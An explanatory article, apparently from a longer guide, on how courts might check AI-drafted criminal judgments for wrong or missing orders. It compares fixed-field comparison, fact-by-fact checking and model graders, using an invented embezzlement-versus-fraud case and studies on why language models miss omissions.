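> Marta Lind is guilty of embezzlement. The court sentences her to 14 months in prison, less 41 days in custody, and confiscates her laptop. She must pay Jonas Berg 8,600 euros and the costs of the case. She may appeal to the regional court within ten days.

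The charge is wrong and the fine is missing.

### Comparing fixed fields

The first method works like this:

1. The court decides which fields every judgment of this type needs.
2. Software takes the value of each field from the source, ideally a form that the judge has filled in.
3. Software finds the same fields in the draft.
4. A program compares each pair and raises an alarm if the values differ or one is empty.

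For Lind's draft, a list of four fields gives this result:

| Field | Judge's decision or the law | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Fraud | Embezzlement | Alarm |
| Prison term | 14 months | 14 months | Match |
| Fine | 3,000 euros | Nothing found | Alarm |
| Appeal deadline | Ten days | Ten days | Match |

The program catches a missing fine as easily as a wrong charge, because an empty field also fails to match. The software that scores drafts in *JuDGE* reads charges, prison terms and fines in much the same way. The appeal deadline has to come from a table of legal deadlines.

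The check misses errors in anything outside the list. These four fields don't include the laptop, so a draft that omitted its confiscation would pass. The method also fails if the source is incomplete. If the judge forgot to enter the fine, both fields would be empty and match. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) deliberately creates this problem in a test of software that looks for outdated legal clauses. A simple lookup flags exactly the clauses that a record marks as replaced. The test then deletes a quarter or half of the record's links, and the lookup can no longer flag the clauses whose links are gone.

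The hardest step is usually finding the fields in the draft. A judgment may express 14 months as "one year and two months", or mention the fine in its reasons but not in its operative part. Software that searches the whole document would find "3,000 euros" in the reasons and report a match, so it should look for penalties only in the operative part.

Earlier convictions cause a similar problem. *AR-BENCH* reused the JuDGE data and found that some charge labels in that data were wrong, especially in cases with several charges, because they mixed up a defendant's past offences with the current ones. If Lind had an old conviction for theft, software could take "theft" as her present charge.

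A model can cope with more varied wording than fixed search patterns can. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) extracted the sentence that states the established facts from criminal-court decisions and compared the results with 400 reference statements. A model alone found a factual statement in 98.75% of cases. Using search patterns first, and the model only where they failed, raised this to 99.5%, and the extracted text matched the reference exactly in 92% of cases. Short fields should be easier to extract than whole sentences, but small error rates add up. If software read each of four fields correctly 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, about 2% of correct drafts would have at least one misread field (1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 0.02).

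A misread field normally causes a false alarm, which takes a clerk a minute to deal with. It is more dangerous when a model supplies a value that the draft doesn't contain, for example by reporting a fine of 3,000 euros because the judge's notes were also in its input. The software should therefore require the model to quote the exact words that support each value, and check that they appear in the draft. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that does this for legal citations. A model extracts them, and a program then searches the judgment for each one. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026), a model that extracts sentencing factors in traffic cases must link each factor to its source passage, and a person must validate the results.

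### Checking small facts

A list of fields works for orders but not for a summary of testimony, because nobody knows in advance what a witness will say. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for summaries of depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. A deposition transcript can run to hundreds of pages.

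The prototype first has a model break the transcript into short, self-contained facts, each with the page and line numbers that support it. A model then checks whether each fact appears in the summary and marks it as fully present (2), partially present (1) or missing (0). The user sees a list of the partially present and missing facts, can jump to the passage that supports each one, and decides what to add.

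The prototype also checks the summary's citations against the source, which can expose unsupported statements. In one example, the summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the $10 million but not life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as accurate but insufficient and left the correction to the user.

Applied to Lind's draft, the method would begin with facts from the judge's decision:

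| Fact from the decision | In the draft | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Lind is guilty of fraud | Guilty of embezzlement | 0 or 1 |
| Lind must serve 14 months in prison | Yes | 2 |
| Lind must pay a fine of 3,000 euros | No | 0 |

The fine gets a clear 0. A model might give the charge a 1, though, because the draft does convict Lind of something. Checking in the other direction helps here, because nothing in the judge's decision supports "embezzlement".

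Partial marks are useful because counting only missing items can hide serious faults. *Beyond Omission* (2026) checks models' answers in Bengali and English against lists of the information each task requires. The main measure of omissions showed no difference between the languages, but the two open-weight models did clearly worse in Bengali when the researchers also measured whether the answers met each requirement properly. A model can mention a required step but get a value wrong or leave out a condition. A judgment that told Lind she could appeal, without giving the deadline, would have the same kind of fault.

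Nobody knows yet how well the deposition prototype works. Farzi and colleagues set it up with nine transcripts from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines, and report neither accuracy figures nor a trial with lawyers. It uses two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku to check them. A long transcript also produces many facts that a good summary should leave out. Until users can mark some facts as vital, a feature that is still only planned, the tool could list one important omission among 200 unimportant ones.

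### Asking a model grader

The third method, which is the simplest to set up, is to give a model the judge's decision and the draft and ask whether the draft is correct. In Lind's case, the model would probably catch "embezzlement", because it can compare the word with "fraud". It might then report only that error and miss the fine. In the Polish exam, Karp and colleagues found that a model grader's marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

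A grader that sees only the facts of the case and not the judge's decision has a harder task. It could work out that selling someone a flat you don't own is fraud. But if the law allows a fine without requiring one, the facts wouldn't show whether the judge had imposed it.

*AR-BENCH* (January 2026) tests this harder job on 8,700 annotated Chinese criminal decisions, each with one defendant. Researchers planted six kinds of error:

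| Part | Planted error | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Wrong offence | Replaced the offence with one that courts easily confuse with it |
| Charge | Missing offence | Kept one of several offences |
| Prison term | Outside the legal range | Moved the term above or below the range |
| Prison term | Ignores the circumstances | Gave a mitigated case a term near the maximum, or an aggravated one a term near the minimum |
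| Fine | Outside a fixed range | Moved the fine beyond the limits |
| Fine | Outside a proportional range | Broke a limit tied to the sum involved, such as one to five times that sum |

Fourteen models had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify it as an error of charge, prison term or fine, and correct it. These are some of the F1 scores, averaged across the possible answers:

| Model | Detect | Classify | Correct |
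|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| LawLLM-7B, a legal model | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The classification scores are too high because the researchers left out answers their software could not read, and models often failed to name any error at this stage. Correction was much harder than detection. Wrong fines were the hardest errors to detect, especially those tied to a sum of money. When correcting charges, models replaced wrong offences well but struggled to restore missing ones.

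Even the best-scoring model would raise many false alarms in a court where most drafts are correct. Qwen3-Max's recall averaged 0.90 across correct and faulty judgments. If it caught 90% of faulty drafts and passed 90% of correct ones, and 50 of a court's 1,000 drafts were faulty, it would flag 45 faulty drafts and 95 correct ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

The test also compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on 150 judgments. The people scored 0.495 for detecting errors and the model 0.485. Both probably did better than these scores suggest. If all 150 judgments contained an error, the F1 for "no error" would be 0, and the average of the "error" and "no error" F1 scores could not exceed 0.5. In that case, the people would have found about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%. The gap was wider for corrections, where the people scored 0.70 and the model 0.54.

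The most useful result for a court may come from an experiment that varied what Qwen3-Max could read. Given only the facts and the faulty judgment, the model was right about whether there was an error 91.8% of the time. Adding the original, correct reasons raised this to 97.1%, but adding the text of the relevant laws lowered it to 95.8%. A model checking a judgment therefore probably works better with the judge's own notes than with the text of the laws.

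These scores don't show whether a grader would catch the errors in Lind's draft. The planted errors in fines are wrong amounts, and the models are instructed to ignore appeal deadlines and compensation. Some of the planted errors are also easier to spot than a single wrong word. In one example, the researchers changed "contract fraud" to "fraud" but also raised the fine from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan.

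### Why missing text is hard to detect

Most language models rely on a mechanism called attention. When the model processes a word, it gives a weight to each of the other words it can see and draws mainly on those with high weights. When it processes "embezzlement" in Lind's draft, it can give a high weight to "fraud" in the judge's decision. The draft omits the fine, so it has no words about the fine for the model to give weight to. To find the omission, the model has to start from the fine in the source, look for it in the draft and recognise that it is missing.

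In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify lines missing from a text. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, and gave each model both the original and the shortened version. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 0.71. No model scored above 0.40 on code changes. A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions, because the remaining lines were unchanged.

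Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 0.995 on poems and at least 0.86 on code. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would be easier to spot in a poem or code than an invented fine would be in a judgment.

When Fu and colleagues put a "missing line" marker wherever they had removed something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A reviewer can't add such markers to a finished draft without already knowing what is missing, but a court can build them into its templates. If every draft has a line for "Fine", both a model and a judge can see when it has been left blank.

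Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for courts, because a draft is more likely to omit one fine than half its orders. A court can't simply use the program that solves *AbsenceBench*, because a drafting tool rewords the judge's notes. The comparison of fixed fields still works because it turns both texts into values that a program can compare.

A later study, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models are weak at listing what should be there. Models were given a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model scored between 0.60 and 0.77 when they judged one word at a time, but 0.26 to 0.48 when they wrote out all the words that fit. When models reviewed finished lists, they detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A reviewer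 can check an extra item directly, but has to reconstruct the list to find an omission.

This matters for the second method, which starts by asking a model for a complete list of facts. But Chen and colleagues mostly had models answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01 on tasks with a clear rule. Models that wrote the rule as a small program also scored about 0.99. Where a rule determines what a judgment must contain, a court can write the list itself.

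### Model graders on clinical notes

The most detailed study of graders and omissions comes from medicine. Many clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and a model grader may then compare the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tested such graders on 495 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error was an omission in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

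The researchers built eight graders that differed in what they checked, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they ran. They first measured how often each grader scored a faulty note below the complete version of the same note; guessing would give 0.5. The graders reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

A real clinic has only one version of a note, with no perfect version to compare it with. Given single notes, none of the eight graders could usefully tell incomplete notes from complete ones. Rewording the instructions, optimising them automatically and repeating the runs mostly made the graders flag more or fewer of both complete and incomplete notes.

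Detection improved when the software first listed the facts and then checked each one:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists about 39 facts.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. A model gives a separate verdict on whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

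The researchers also found a single, longer set of instructions that made one model carry out much the same procedure by itself, if it had enough room to reason. These are the results on single notes:

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grader, one yes-or-no question on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Grader, average of eight scores for accuracy and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
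| Separate steps, as listed above | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One model told to list and check | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps cost about 45 US cents per note and the single model about 5 cents, but only the separate steps identified the missing fact. A clerk can act much faster on a report that the fine is missing than on a score of 9 out of 10.

Giving an ordinary grader the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, closed about a third of the gap. Asking for a verdict on each fact closed the rest. Averaging those verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Complete notes had an average coverage of 0.953 and incomplete ones 0.929.

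Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. In 57 of the pairs, the researchers deleted a fact from its main place but left a full restatement, usually under another heading. The separate steps caught none of these omissions, and the single model caught four.

The separate steps were also poor at detecting invented facts, since an invention doesn't make any real fact disappear, so they need to be combined with another check for false statements. The settings did not transfer to real notes. The two methods raised alarms on 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. The single model returned to a usable level only when the researchers chose a new threshold, which gave 32.2% detection with 5.2% false alarms.

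### Would judgments give the same results?

A grader that compares a judgment with a case file can struggle to detect omissions, because an omission leaves no text to examine. Graders that compare a note with a transcript have the same problem. TriBench-Ko's results on Korean court decisions are consistent with this, since models were much worse at recognising incomplete summaries than false ones.

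The failure on repeated facts is particularly worrying for courts because judgments are designed to repeat information. The reasons explain why Lind deserves a fine, and the operative part imposes it. If the draft omitted the fine only from the operative part, a grader that searched the whole judgment could find it in the reasons and report nothing missing. Yet the office that enforces the sentence may see only the operative part. The study suggests checking each section of a note separately, which would be easier in a judgment because its parts have fixed functions.

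We also have good reason to expect better results for judgments. A consultation has dozens of facts, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which ones belong in the note, whereas Lind's judgment has eight required items. The judge can supply them on a form, so no model has to extract them from a conversation. Software could then do most of the checking by comparing fixed fields, and the clinical results would matter little.

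Software checks matter more for a summary of a long case file, where the source is messy and nobody has a list to check against. The clinical figures are probably a better guide there, though a rough one. The main results come from one family of models, mostly run without room to reason before answering. Graders from a second family did somewhat better on single notes. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with judgments. That would require a set of complete judgments, copies with one order removed, and a count of how many copies and how many originals each method flags.

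### A judge's check for inconsistencies

Some judges already use a model to check text that they wrote themselves. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court in England and Wales, describes doing this in his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). When he has finished a judgment, he gives it to a secure version of Microsoft Copilot and asks for any internal inconsistencies. He finds it "remarkably effective" and has clarified the wording of draft judgments as a result, though he doesn't always agree with the suggestions.

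Checking a judgment for internal inconsistencies is a sensible use of a model, because the passages to be compared are all in the text. If Lind's judgment gave 14 months in the reasons and 41 in the operative part, the model could compare the two. It could also flag a fine that appears in the reasons but not among the orders.

The check doesn't compare the judgment with an outside source, so it can't find an error repeated throughout, such as "embezzlement" used wrongly in every part. It also can't find a fine or an appeal notice that is missing from the whole judgment, because the omission contradicts nothing in the text. Birss's own judgments are less prone to some of these errors because he writes them himself. A judge who runs the same check on a machine-written draft should first compare the draft with the decision.

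His account is one judge's experience and gives no count of errors found or missed. He also points out that these systems don't always answer the same question the same way. A second run might therefore find an inconsistency that the first one missed.

### Combining a judge with software

A court doesn't have to choose between a judge and software, but adding their success rates together can be misleading. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts lack a required term, the judge catches 80% of them, and the software catches 60% of those the judge misses:

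- drafts the judge misses = 50 × 0.20 = 10
- of these, drafts the software catches = 10 × 0.60 = 6
- incomplete judgments that remain = 10 − 6 = 4

The calculation assumes that the software does as well on the judge's 10 misses as on any other draft. The software may instead catch 30 of the 50, all among the 40 that the judge already caught, in which case all 10 would remain. The true figure could be anywhere between these two results, and a court can find it only by recording which errors the judge and the software each catch.

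A judge and checking software are likely to miss the same errors if both rely on the same text. If the reasons mention "3,000 euros" but the orders leave it out, both may miss the omission. They should have fewer missed errors in common if the judge works from memory of the hearing and the software uses a form that the judge filled in before the draft existed.

A 60% detection rate may also be optimistic. The separate steps in the clinical study had a detection rate of only 24.6%. If the software caught that share of the judge's misses, seven or eight incomplete judgments would remain. With that method's false-alarm rate of 2.7%, someone would also have to check about 26 alarms on complete drafts.

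Judges may read less carefully once they know that software has checked the draft. If the share of incomplete drafts that the judge caught fell from 80% to 60%, the judge would miss 20, and software that caught 60% of those would leave 8. That is fewer than the judge would miss alone at 80%, but twice as many as in the first calculation. If the software caught only 24.6% of the 20, about 15 would remain, which is more than a careful judge would miss without software. Showing the software's result only after the judge has finished reading would reduce this risk.
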